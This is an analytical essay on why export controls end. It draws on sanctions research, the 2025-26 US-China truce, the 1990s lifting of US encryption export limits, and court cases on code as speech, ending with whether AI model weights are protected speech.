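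McGillivray and Stam (2004), in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, tested whether a change of leader ends sanctions. They applied a hazard model, which estimates how likely a sanction still in force is to end in the next period, to 272 observations of 47 sanctions. A change of leader in a nondemocratic country was strongly related to the end of sanctions, whether that country had imposed them or was their target. A change of leader in a democracy made no difference. In their theory, democratic and nondemocratic leaders depend on different kinds of supporters. An autocrat who relies on a small group may be replaced by one who relies on another group with different interests, while a new democratic leader still needs broad public support.

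*The termination of international sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) distinguishes sanctions that end because the target complies from those that end because the government that imposed them (the sender) gives up. Its competing risks model estimates the chance of each outcome separately, since a factor that makes one more likely may not affect the other.

| Outcome | What made it more likely |
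|---|---|
| The target complies | A weak economy and high political volatility in the target |
| The sender gives up | Political alignment between the two countries; a change of leader in the sender |

The studies seem to disagree about leaders, because many senders are democracies, but their different methods may explain this. If a new president is more likely to abandon a sanction but no more likely to obtain compliance, a model that combines the two kinds of ending could miss the effect. McGillivray and Stam also studied only 47 sanctions, so they could easily have missed a modest effect in democracies.

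CoCom lasted through ten American presidencies, from Truman's to Clinton's, which fits the older study. But it also lasted through every change of Soviet leader from Stalin to Gorbachev, which is unexpected given that study's findings. The finding on political alignment fits CoCom's history better. Members relaxed their rules on China as Washington and Beijing grew closer, and they disbanded the committee when Russia was no longer an enemy.

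These results apply only partly to technology controls. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) defines sanctions as restrictions that governments use to promote political objectives towards another country. A sanction usually comes with a demand, and the target can end it by complying, whereas a technology control is often meant to keep a rival weaker for as long as possible. The Soviet Union could have complied with CoCom's lists only by ceasing to be a military rival, so the 73% figure is a poor guide to how often governments lift such controls.

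Some export controls do work like sanctions. Reagan's pipeline controls were a response to martial law in Poland, and the first Trump administration restricted the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE for violating American sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Controls like these should be easier to trade away, because they already depend on the target's conduct.

### The US-China truce of November 2025

American officials have long tried to use export controls as a bargaining tool, as the Nixon administration did with Moscow. Some State Department officials later wanted to ease the controls to encourage arms-control agreements. Companies complained that "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts. CoCom's other members refused to let the committee become a political instrument.

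The clearest recent bargain concerned a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A listed company could avoid the requirement by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies.

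China imposed export controls on certain rare earths, metals important to electronics and magnets, in April 2025. In October it greatly widened them and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in South Korea. In November China paused the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had been in effect for about six weeks, for the same period.

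The suspensions were due to end in November 2026. The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reports that in late September the two governments agreed to extend the truce by two months, cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and hold a dialogue on AI. Each side then extended its own suspensions.

| Suspended measure | Original end of suspension | New end |
|---|---|---|
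| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths and other goods | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The ban in the last row dates from 2024. The same suspension also covers stricter checks on graphite buyers, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (People's Daily, 2026).

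Neither the spread of technology nor fading fear of China easily explains the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The rule depended on who owned a buyer, so no foreign product could have made it obsolete in six weeks, and there is little sign that Washington came to trust China in that time. Exporters may have wanted relief from checking their customers' ownership, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) states that the bureau did not consider public comments on the rule when it extended the suspension. Although companies could still have lobbied the White House, the matching dates point to a bargain between governments.

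Washington added controls elsewhere despite the truce. BIS issued new limits on AI chips and remote access to computing power on 16 November 2026, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. They were friendly in public, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new chip limits as a test of the truce.

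Governments sometimes trade away important controls as well as minor ones. In August 2025 Trump reversed his own restrictions on a Nvidia chip and on chip-design software, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. Those restrictions and the Affiliates Rule were only weeks or months old when he gave them up, and the executive could suspend them without Congress. Trump could not have offered Xi an end to the ban on satellite exports in the same way, because Congress had written it into law.

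## What ended the US limits on strong cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades American law treated strong encryption as a munition, but most of the export limits disappeared in about 16 months, between September 1998 and January 2000. All the likely causes were present by then: foreign firms were selling encryption, American firms were lobbying, and Congress was considering bills to loosen the limits. Each of the four explanations predicts something different.

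| Explanation | What should have happened before the limits fell | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the technology | Foreign buyers could get equally strong products elsewhere | The limits fell while American firms had no serious foreign rivals |
| Pressure from exporters | Firms organised, and the new rules gave them what they wanted | Officials acted for reasons of their own |
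| Legal form | The executive changed its mind and could act without Congress | The limits lasted long after officials wanted them gone |
| Threat and bargaining | Officials came to fear foreign encryption less, or got something in return | The limits fell while the fear was as great as before |

### Key length

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. Someone without the key can try every possible value, and each extra bit doubles the number of values to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many.

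In January 1997 it took 3.5 hours to break a 40-bit key, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. At that speed, a 56-bit key would have taken up to 26 years to break. By 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had broken a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes with the help of nearly 100,000 personal computers. Even at that rate, trying every 128-bit key would take about 12 billion billion years.

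In 1996, a group of cryptographers recommended keys of at least 75 bits to resist serious attackers, and 90 bits to protect information for another 20 years (quoted in Reinhold 1999, *Strong Cryptography*). A 56-bit key was already 19 bits too short to resist serious attackers, with about 1/500,000 as many possible values as a 75-bit key. Adding 15 bits over 20 years works out to one bit every 16 months, close to the pace at which the government raised its computer limits in the 1990s.

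A longer key adds almost no burden for the user, and Reinhold saw no technical reason to use fewer than 128 bits. Key length therefore differs from computer speed as an export-control threshold, because few firms could build a faster computer, but a programmer who could write a 40-bit product could usually write a 128-bit one.

Online trade needed the longer keys to protect shoppers' credit card numbers and customers' bank accounts. The number of Internet host computers grew from 5.8 million in January 1995 to 43.2 million in January 1999. The limits also caused problems for firms with foreign offices. In the record of a June 1999 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Senator John Ashcroft described constituents in Missouri who could not send their own Singapore office the encryption they used at home (*S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade*, 2002).

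Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* why even weak encryption worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, but an agency that scans the world's traffic has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If even a few per cent of messages were encrypted, spending a month on each would be hopeless.

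### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In the early 1990s the State Department, advised by the NSA, generally allowed exports of commercial encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms could sometimes get the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit system that the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data.

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. The Clinton administration responded in April 1993 by proposing the Clipper chip, which would also encrypt calls strongly. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen. This arrangement is called key escrow, or key recovery in its later forms. The National Research Council describes the government's response as partly an effort to prevent a mass market in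 telephones that police could not tap.

Virtually all the written comments on the Clipper chip proposal opposed it, but the administration adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard. In May a computer scientist, Matt Blaze, found a flaw that let users block government access, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), and the chip never sold well.

The administration then proposed that private companies hold the keys, and it used export licences as the incentive. American law put no limit on encryption at home, and officials doubted that they could get one through Congress. But most firms did not want to make one version for Americans and a weaker one for foreigners. Diffie and Landau add that selling a stronger version at home would have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Export controls could therefore also limit the encryption that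 Americans could buy.

Supporters of key recovery disputed the objection that criminals would avoid it. They argued that criminals had kept using telephones through decades of wiretaps because telephones were cheap and everyone else had one. Criminals would also have to deal with banks and airlines, whose systems would have recoverable keys. Businesses also wanted spare keys for their own use, because employees lose them.

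But a foreign buyer had little reason to choose a product whose keys American agencies could obtain. Cryptographers warned that key recovery would create a new and vulnerable path to people's data. Reinhold quotes an internal government memo reporting that even police forces were reluctant to buy escrowed radios, which could cause gaps in reception of up to ten seconds.

The scheme also needed other governments' cooperation, because otherwise customers could buy unescrowed products from foreign firms. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mainly rich countries, agreed only that national policies "may" allow lawful access to keys. The European Commission expressed strong reservations that October.

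### From key recovery to free export, 1996–2000

The administration retreated in four main steps.

| Rules issued | What American firms could export |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | Any key length with key recovery; 56 bits without it for two years, if the firm undertook to develop it |
| December 1998 | 56 bits without key recovery to most of the world; any key length to most foreign subsidiaries of American firms, and to banks, insurers, health bodies and online merchants in about 45 countries |
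| January 2000 | Retail products of any key length to most of the world; other products of any key length to non-government buyers |
| October 2000 | Most products of any key length, for governments as well, in 23 countries including all of the European Union |

Vice President Al Gore announced the 1996 policy on 1 October, and in November Clinton signed the order that moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control. But many of the new conditions resembled the old munitions rules, and the Justice Department gained a vote on encryption exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Licences for 56-bit products lasted only six months, so that Commerce could refuse to renew them if a firm made no progress on key recovery.

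In September 1997 Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, asked Congress to require key recovery in products sold inside the United States. Gore said this was the FBI's view, not a change of policy. The following spring Commerce Secretary William Daley said the administration had the right policy but failed to carry it out. In September 1998 Gore dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

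On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would stop restricting the export of most encryption products by key length. The Commerce Department published the rules on 14 January 2000.

### Foreign products and foreign governments

Trusted Information Systems, a computer security company, counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 American ones in December 1997. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University found 805 foreign products from 35 countries. Of these, 167 used algorithms that the researchers considered too strong for even the most powerful computers to break.

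An industry lobbying group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for the 1999 survey. A *New York Times* article in the Senate Commerce Committee's record also notes that the survey gave no evidence of how many people used these products. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, told the committee that foreign products were often less secure than advertised, and harder to use.

Commerce took a similar position in early 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)* cites a 1995 Commerce and NSA study that found claims of wide foreign availability inaccurate. It described American encryption as better on the whole and found no serious threat to American dominance of the market. But the same document acknowledges that few if any customers examined a product's cryptography before buying. They chose by price, features and advertised strength. A foreign firm advertising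 128-bit encryption could therefore beat an American firm offering 56-bit, even with a worse product. Siemens was already telling customers abroad that they could not get such strong encryption from an American manufacturer.

The two sides were partly arguing about different buyers. A terrorist group or a hostile army needs only one good foreign product, so the surveys are strong evidence that the limits could not stop a determined enemy. But the NSA also worried that people who had never thought about encryption would start using it if it came built into ordinary software, most of which American firms made. A count of 805 products, many of them perhaps obscure, is weak evidence of whether the limits were still slowing that change. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, think it succeeded in holding back widespread encryption for 40 of its 50 years.

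Encryption could also spread without anyone shipping a product. Phil Zimmermann wrote a 128-bit program called Pretty Good Privacy, which an unknown person posted on the Internet. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for years but took no action against him. In March 1998 the American company that had bought his firm announced that a Swiss company would legally get around the limits by writing its own version from specifications in Zimmermann's published book, which anyone could export. Programmers abroad could also add encryption to an American open-source operating system that lacked it, because anyone may read and change open-source code.

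But foreign products were on sale well before 1999, so their availability can't explain the date of the reversal. The actions of foreign governments explain more of the timing. In December 1998 the Wassenaar members appeared to agree on tighter limits. Their list had exempted all mass-market encryption software, and they now added controls on products with keys longer than 64 bits. Reinhold reports that the United States had threatened Sweden with trade sanctions to get its agreement. Nine months later the United States announced that it would drop most of its own limits.

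The agreement required less than American officials had hoped. It also freed all products of up to 56 bits, and each member could still decide what to approve above the new threshold. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, told the senators in June 1999 that governments had to review stronger products but did not have to stop them. Finland, Ireland, Canada and Germany announced support for liberal export rules. Israel and South Africa, which sold encryption, were not members.

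Diffie and Landau write that the allies also did not follow Washington because of Echelon, a network through which the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries intercepted commercial communications. After a report for the European Parliament described the network, many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. Their governments, which had disagreed about encryption, now wanted it as protection against American interception.

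In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption export controls among its members and several close partners. The last American step followed directly, when the United States announced matching changes on 17 July. This is good evidence that controls end when the technology is available elsewhere, but that availability depended on foreign governments' refusal to restrict their own firms. If they had enforced the 1998 agreement strictly, the same 805 products would have been much harder to buy.

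### Exporters and Congress

The Economic Strategy Institute estimated in 1998 that the limits would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. (Reinhold gives the lower figure as $37 billion, and Kehl and colleagues give the upper one as $95 billion.) The total included lost sales of encryption, slower growth in industries that relied on encryption, and savings that firms would miss by using the Internet less.

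Spread over five years, the estimate comes to between $7 billion and $19 billion a year. In fiscal year 1998, Commerce approved encryption licences worth about $2 billion. The two figures measure different things, and the licence total excludes exports that needed no licence. But the size of the gap suggests that the estimate depended heavily on assumptions about the wider economy. Representative Bob Goodlatte told the Senate committee that the limits would cost industry $60 billion and 200,000 jobs, citing "one noted study" that he did not name.

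The industry's organising is better evidence than its numbers. More than 100 companies and groups formed Americans for Computer Privacy in March 1998. Its members included Microsoft and America Online, but also the National Rifle Association and a law-enforcement group, which made the campaign harder to dismiss as being about software profits. Six months later, after talks with industry, the government eased the limits substantially for the first time.

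Officials still chose for whom to relax the limits first, and they began with banks. Reinsch explained that banks had a history of helping the authorities when investigators needed records. Lobbying may have forced the government to make concessions, but it made them in an order that suited the police.

In 1996, two years before the lobbying coalition existed, a National Research Council panel of outside experts advised the government to relax export controls gradually, to make DES products easy to export, and not to promote key escrow aggressively. Congress had asked for the study. Thirteen of the panel's 16 members held security clearances, and its chairman had been a senior State Department official under Reagan.

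According to Diffie and Landau, the study had no immediate effect on policy. Gore called his October 1996 plan broadly consistent with the panel's advice, but the plan made 56-bit exports depend on key recovery, the method the panel had called unproven. The government did not drop that condition until the end of 1998. The study was probably most useful to opponents of the controls as support for their arguments, since a panel with so many former officials was hard to accuse of ignoring security, and Goodlatte was still quoting it in 1999.

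Goodlatte's bill, the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, would have freed most exports of generally available encryption. By June 1999 it had 257 co-sponsors in the House, a majority of the 435 members but 33 short of the 290 needed to override a veto if everyone voted. By late July, five House committees had each approved a different version. The Armed Services and Intelligence Committees rewrote the bill to strengthen the President's power over exports. The full House never voted on any version.

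The Senate's bill, the PROTECT Act, was more cautious. It would have freed products of up to 64 bits immediately, and 128-bit products in general only when the government adopted a new encryption standard, or by January 2002 at the latest. Senator John Kerry, who had supported a cautious approach, told the June hearing that he had changed his mind, citing the George Washington University survey presented that day. The foreign products thus helped the exporters' case in Congress, even though Commerce did not accept the argument.

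Reinsch told the same hearing that the Senate bill went further than the administration was willing to consider, but three months later the administration loosened the limits on key length more than the bill would have. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said the administration would not give up meaningful technical review before export or reports afterwards on where products had gone. He said the bills would have removed both. Both bills did provide for a review, but they gave officials only 15 days to complete it.

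Diffie and Landau conclude that the administration gave in to avoid losing control of the issue to Congress. They add that Gore was running for President and needed support in Silicon Valley. Their account fits the timing best, since the SAFE bill had passed its last committees only eight weeks before the announcement. But exporters had not yet won in Congress, because Clinton could have vetoed the bill and the House had not shown that it could override him.

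### The security agencies' part

At the briefing, Hamre denied a news report that the White House had sacrificed security to please the technology industry. He said the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had written the first draft of the new policy.

An official defending a reversal has a strong incentive to say this. In June McNamara had told senators that the PROTECT Act would make the NSA's work "difficult, if not impossible". McCullagh (1999) reports in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* that Attorney General Janet Reno was still warning Congress about encryption in July. It seems unlikely that the agencies stopped worrying over the summer.

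The details of the new rules nevertheless support Hamre. The NSA would see products before firms exported them, and exporters would report many of their sales. Firms could sell retail products freely to foreign governments but needed a licence to sell them anything more specialised. Commerce classed a product as retail if it sold widely, with little customisation or support, and was not meant to protect communications infrastructure. Windows with strong encryption qualified, unlike a custom-built telephone switch. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, because national communications systems were the main target of American interception.

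The Defense Department also needed encryption for its own networks. Hamre called the department the largest single entity operating in cyberspace, and as vulnerable as anyone. To save money, the armed forces were buying more ordinary commercial software, but American firms had little reason to build strong encryption into products they could not sell abroad. The limits protected the government's ability to intercept communications, but they also left its military networks less secure.

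The police got less from the new approach, although key recovery had been mainly for their benefit. McNamara had asked the senators not to confuse the NSA's needs with those of the police. Clinton offered a companion bill that would have provided $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to handle encrypted evidence, but no member introduced it in that Congress. The journalist Rachel Chalmers reported that the administration had also promised the Defense Department $500 million for surveillance technology, and she called the deal a payoff. At the briefing, Hamre said only that the new approach would take "significant investment".

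This was a bargain inside the American government, whereas the fourth explanation concerns bargains between states. Officials had come to see the limits as harming security as well as protecting it, but they feared the targets no less than before. Reno said at the briefing that the new policy would lead more terrorists and criminals to use encryption.

People with the same fear could reach opposite conclusions. Christopher Cox, whose committee had written the Cox report on China, co-sponsored the SAFE bill. He argued that encryption would help Chinese citizens communicate without the Communist Party reading their messages.

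The old limits did not return even after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption within weeks, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea. This suggests that controls do not simply follow the perceived threat. By then, strong encryption was in ordinary products around the world, and a new export rule could not have removed it.

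### A control the executive could change by itself

The executive branch made every change between 1996 and 2000 by order or rule. The September 1999 announcement became law within four months, whereas the satellite control stayed in force for years after the House first voted to let the President loosen it. Legal form therefore helps explain why the limits on cryptography ended so quickly, but not why they had lasted so long, since earlier administrations could have dropped them just as easily.

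The form of the control also gave the administration a reason to act before Congress did. A statute freeing encryption would have bound later Presidents, but they could change a rule. Privacy groups kept asking for a statute after January 2000 for this reason. They reasonably feared a reversal, but no later administration has restored the old limits on key length.

A court ruling had a narrower influence. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing of encryption source code, the form of a program that people write and read, violated the right to free speech. A month later the Justice Department told the Senate that its view had not changed and that the rules remained in full effect. The ruling did not directly free mass-market products, which mostly contain object code, the form that computers run. It may have influenced the January 2000 rules, which freed publicly available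 source code from licensing if its authors charged no royalty. An earlier draft lacked that provision, but industry and privacy groups had also criticised the draft, so it is uncertain how much the ruling contributed to the change.

### What survived

The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) lists three principles the government meant to keep: a one-time technical review before sale, reports after export, and a way to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. The ban on exports to seven states, the same ones in Tier 4 of the computer rules, also stayed in place. Encryption designed for military use remained on the munitions list.

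The government soon eased some of these conditions. From October 2000 a firm selling to the 23 favoured countries could generally ship once it had submitted its product for review, without waiting 30 days. It also dropped the review and reporting requirements for encryption inside short-range wireless devices such as cameras and mobile phones. Foreign nationals working for American firms no longer needed a deemed-export licence to develop encryption.

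The government did not say that the old policy had failed. In its *2000 Foreign Policy Report*, the Bureau of Export Administration still maintained that few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and that the controls "can be very effective". These claims are weak evidence of what officials believed, because the law required such a finding each year for the controls to continue. In fiscal 1999 the bureau approved 1,517 of 1,749 licence applications and denied 20.

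Most of the US control on encryption exports ended in January 2000, and most exports now leave under a licence exception. The control has remained in law since the Cold War, however, and encryption is still on the Commerce list in December 2026.

The old limits also unintentionally weakened security after they ended. To comply with the rules, firms in the 1990s built weak "export-grade" keys into their software, and many systems still accepted those keys after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker force a modern browser or server to use the weak keys. Kehl and colleagues report that an attacker could by then break such a key within hours. FREAK exposed traffic between at least hundreds of thousands of websites and Apple and Android devices, 15 years after American firms stopped needing export-grade keys.

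## Whether courts can end an export control

Encryption is also where American courts came closest to striking down an export control. The 1999 ruling against the encryption rules rested on free speech because exporters had almost no other ground on which to sue, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained.

### Why licensing decisions rarely reach a judge

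Someone harmed by a federal agency's decision can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, but Congress exempted most export decisions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section exempts nearly everything officials do under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from ordinary court review and from the usual duty to take public comments on a new rule. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section gave actions under the 1979 Act the same exemption. For the munitions list, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative Procedures* section excludes review on the ground that controlling arms exports is a "highly discretionary" part of foreign affairs.

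Judges also have their own reasons to defer to officials. They know less about foreign threats, and the Constitution leaves foreign affairs mainly to the President and Congress. A mistaken ruling against a control is hard to correct once the goods have left the country.

| Type of claim | What the challenger must show | Open to exporters? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | The decision was unlawful, lacked evidence or had no reasonable explanation | Almost never |
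| Action beyond legal powers | The agency broke a clear and mandatory command in the statute | Yes, but it rarely succeeds |
| Constitutional claim | The control violates a right such as free speech | Yes |

The second type of claim failed in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022). Commerce had put a Chinese spinning mill on its Entity List for using forced labour. The 2018 Act tells Commerce to list foreign parties that pose certain threats, such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and the company pointed out that human rights are not among them. But the Act mentions human rights elsewhere as a purpose of export controls, and it also lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry it out. The judges found that the Act did not clearly forbid the listing, and they repeated an earlier description of such claims as a "Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate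 attempt with little chance of success.

FedEx had lost a similar case in the same court 11 days earlier. FedEx objected that Commerce could punish it for carrying a restricted item even if it didn't know what was in the package. *Contrary to National Security*, a law-journal article on the Entity List, suggests that FedEx might have done better under ordinary review.

A case about a different kind of list suggests how companies fare when ordinary court review is available. The Defense Department publishes a list of "Chinese military companies", which Congress did not exempt from such review. DJI, a Chinese drone maker, challenged its listing, and in August the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) rejected three of its four arguments. DJI won on the fourth, which disputed the finding that it contributes to China's defence industry. The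 department had blacked out its whole explanation of that finding, and the lower court was wrong to hold that the unclassified record supported it. But the department had already listed DJI again in June, with new reasons, so even a successful challenge may not get a company off such a list.

Donohue (2026) finds courts less willing to defer on matters that touch national security, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop accepting an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable. Moloney (2025) worries about what this means for BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security". The danger to export controls seems small while the exemption stands. The spinning mill lost under a test that was already harder for challengers to meet than the one the Supreme Court abandoned. Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately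 Subject to Court Review* (2025) reports a former official's view that, for the same reason, a March 2025 government notice classing trade as a foreign affairs function was unlikely to change much for export controls immediately.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three Americans challenged the encryption rules in the 1990s by arguing that source code is speech. Philip Karn, an engineer, got the first ruling. The State Department let him export a cryptography textbook but required a licence for a floppy disk containing source code printed in the same book. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a district judge in Washington refused to review the classification of the disk as a munition because the arms export statute forbids such review. On the constitutional claim, he assumed that the code was speech but upheld the rule because it was not aimed at the ideas in the code. An appeals court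 sent the case back in 1997, after control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, and the case never produced a ruling that bound other courts.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that took up less than four printed pages. He was partly making a political point about the export rules, which controlled encryption but not hash functions (functions that reduce data to a short string of digits). Snuffle showed how to turn any good hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later exempted the paper.

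Bernstein sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code was speech, then struck down the State Department's rules in December 1996 and Commerce's replacement rules in August 1997. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that she suspended her order two weeks later while the government appealed, so the controls stayed in force.

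The federal appeals court for the western states agreed with her by two votes to one, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional. The judges reasoned in two steps:

- Cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs, so a licence to publish it is a licence to speak.
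- A licensing system for speech needs firm deadlines and prompt review by a court, and this one had neither. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the President, who could take as long as he liked, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

The bar on court review, which protects export controls from most lawsuits, therefore counted against this control. The Supreme Court has suggested that the government may stop a publication that would directly and immediately endanger the nation, but the government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would do so.

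The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought source code was mainly a tool for building encryption machines. He wrote that most people want it to keep their messages secret, not to learn about cryptography. In his view, Bernstein could claim protection for his own academic use but could not overturn the rules for everyone. The third judge joined the majority but acknowledged that Nelson's view had some merit.

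On 30 September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding. The new encryption rules came out in January 2000, before the rehearing, and in April the court returned the case to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer said the government would not enforce several parts of them. For example, researchers working together at a conference would not have to email the regulators whenever they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She said Bernstein could return to court if he faced a concrete threat of enforcement, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein 2003).

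Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. He sued and lost in the district court, then won a partial victory on appeal. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

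But the judges in *Junger* sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new regulations, without finding the controls unconstitutional. They set out an intermediate standard, under which the government must show that the harm it fears is real and that its rule would directly reduce it. *Junger* is the only appellate ruling from the three encryption cases that still stands as precedent on whether code is speech, and it binds only the federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

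### Whether the lawsuits ended the encryption limits

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says that its challenge to the encryption controls helped establish that "code is speech". Some lawyers also credit the 1999 ruling with much of the industry's victory. The timing is consistent with this view, since the White House announced the end of most limits four months later.

No court order forced the government to lift controls on anything. Patel's order was on hold throughout the appeal, and lawyers advised companies in May 1999 to keep applying for licences. The appeals court's opinion did not cover object code, so it excluded most commercial products. The government also had stronger reasons than the litigation to relax the controls, above all the bills in Congress and the refusal of foreign governments to restrict their own firms.

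The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the lawsuits made it riskier for the government to control publication. Continuing to fight Bernstein would have risked a Supreme Court ruling that limited the licensing of software in general. By exempting published source code, the government satisfied its most sympathetic opponents and gave up little, since programmers abroad could already write their own encryption. The promises of 2002 are the clearest example, because the government made them in court nearly three years after the industry had won most of what it wanted.

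The lawsuits may have helped the rest of the control last. Each government concession left Bernstein with less to challenge, until Judge Patel had no live dispute to decide. The review and reporting rules the government cared about most never faced a final constitutional ruling.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing a working plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department told it to take the files down because putting them online might be an unlicensed arms export. The company sued in 2015 but failed to get a preliminary injunction against the rule. In 2018 the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to let the company publish the files.

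A group of states led by Washington then sued to stop the government from loosening the control. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the change within days and set it aside in 2019, partly because the State Department had not given Congress the required notice. In January 2020 the administration moved most commercial firearms and related files from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which still required a licence to post printer-ready files. The states sued again and won a temporary order, but in *Washington v. Department of State* (2021) the Ninth Circuit lifted it, holding that the export statutes barred courts from reviewing the transfer.

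The exemption from court review therefore protects decisions to loosen controls as well as decisions to impose them. In 2018 the states delayed a change that the executive wanted, but if judges follow the 2021 ruling, opponents of a future loosening will usually have to persuade Congress instead.

The speech argument reached an appeals court through a state law. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give code for printing a gun to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun maker. The law isn't an export control, but Defense Distributed relied on the encryption cases to challenge it. In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*.

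The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but only when the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The *Junger* court had compared source code to a musical score, which musicians use to communicate even though few people can read it. The Third Circuit rejected the comparison because a score can't carry out a task by itself. It added that robbing a bank isn't speech, even if it may be the best way to teach someone how to do it. A court must therefore consider what kind of code is involved, who uses it, for what purpose and what it tells them.

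The ruling left open whether gun files are speech because Defense Distributed had not explained which of its files could program a printer, or what ideas they conveyed, and had turned down a chance to add those facts. The same court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In an August petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code with further signs of expression, a distinction that matters a great deal for AI models.

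### Model weights as speech

If Commerce required a licence to publish a model's weights, the publisher could cite *Junger*. In a comment quoted by Lawfare, civil-society groups led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned Commerce that courts might find such a control unconstitutional, and argued that it could hold back scientific discussion. Their best example would be a university laboratory that releases weights with a paper so that other researchers can check its results, because the Ninth Circuit majority gave peer review as one reason for treating cryptographers' source code as expression.

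The Lawfare article that quotes the comment rejects a general right to publish weights. A programmer can read source code and learn how a method works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. In this respect weights are closer to object code, on which the Ninth Circuit gave no opinion. In a 2001 case about software for unlocking DVDs, another appeals court extended protection to object code because the code could convey information to a programmer. The court still upheld the law because the law restricted what the software did.

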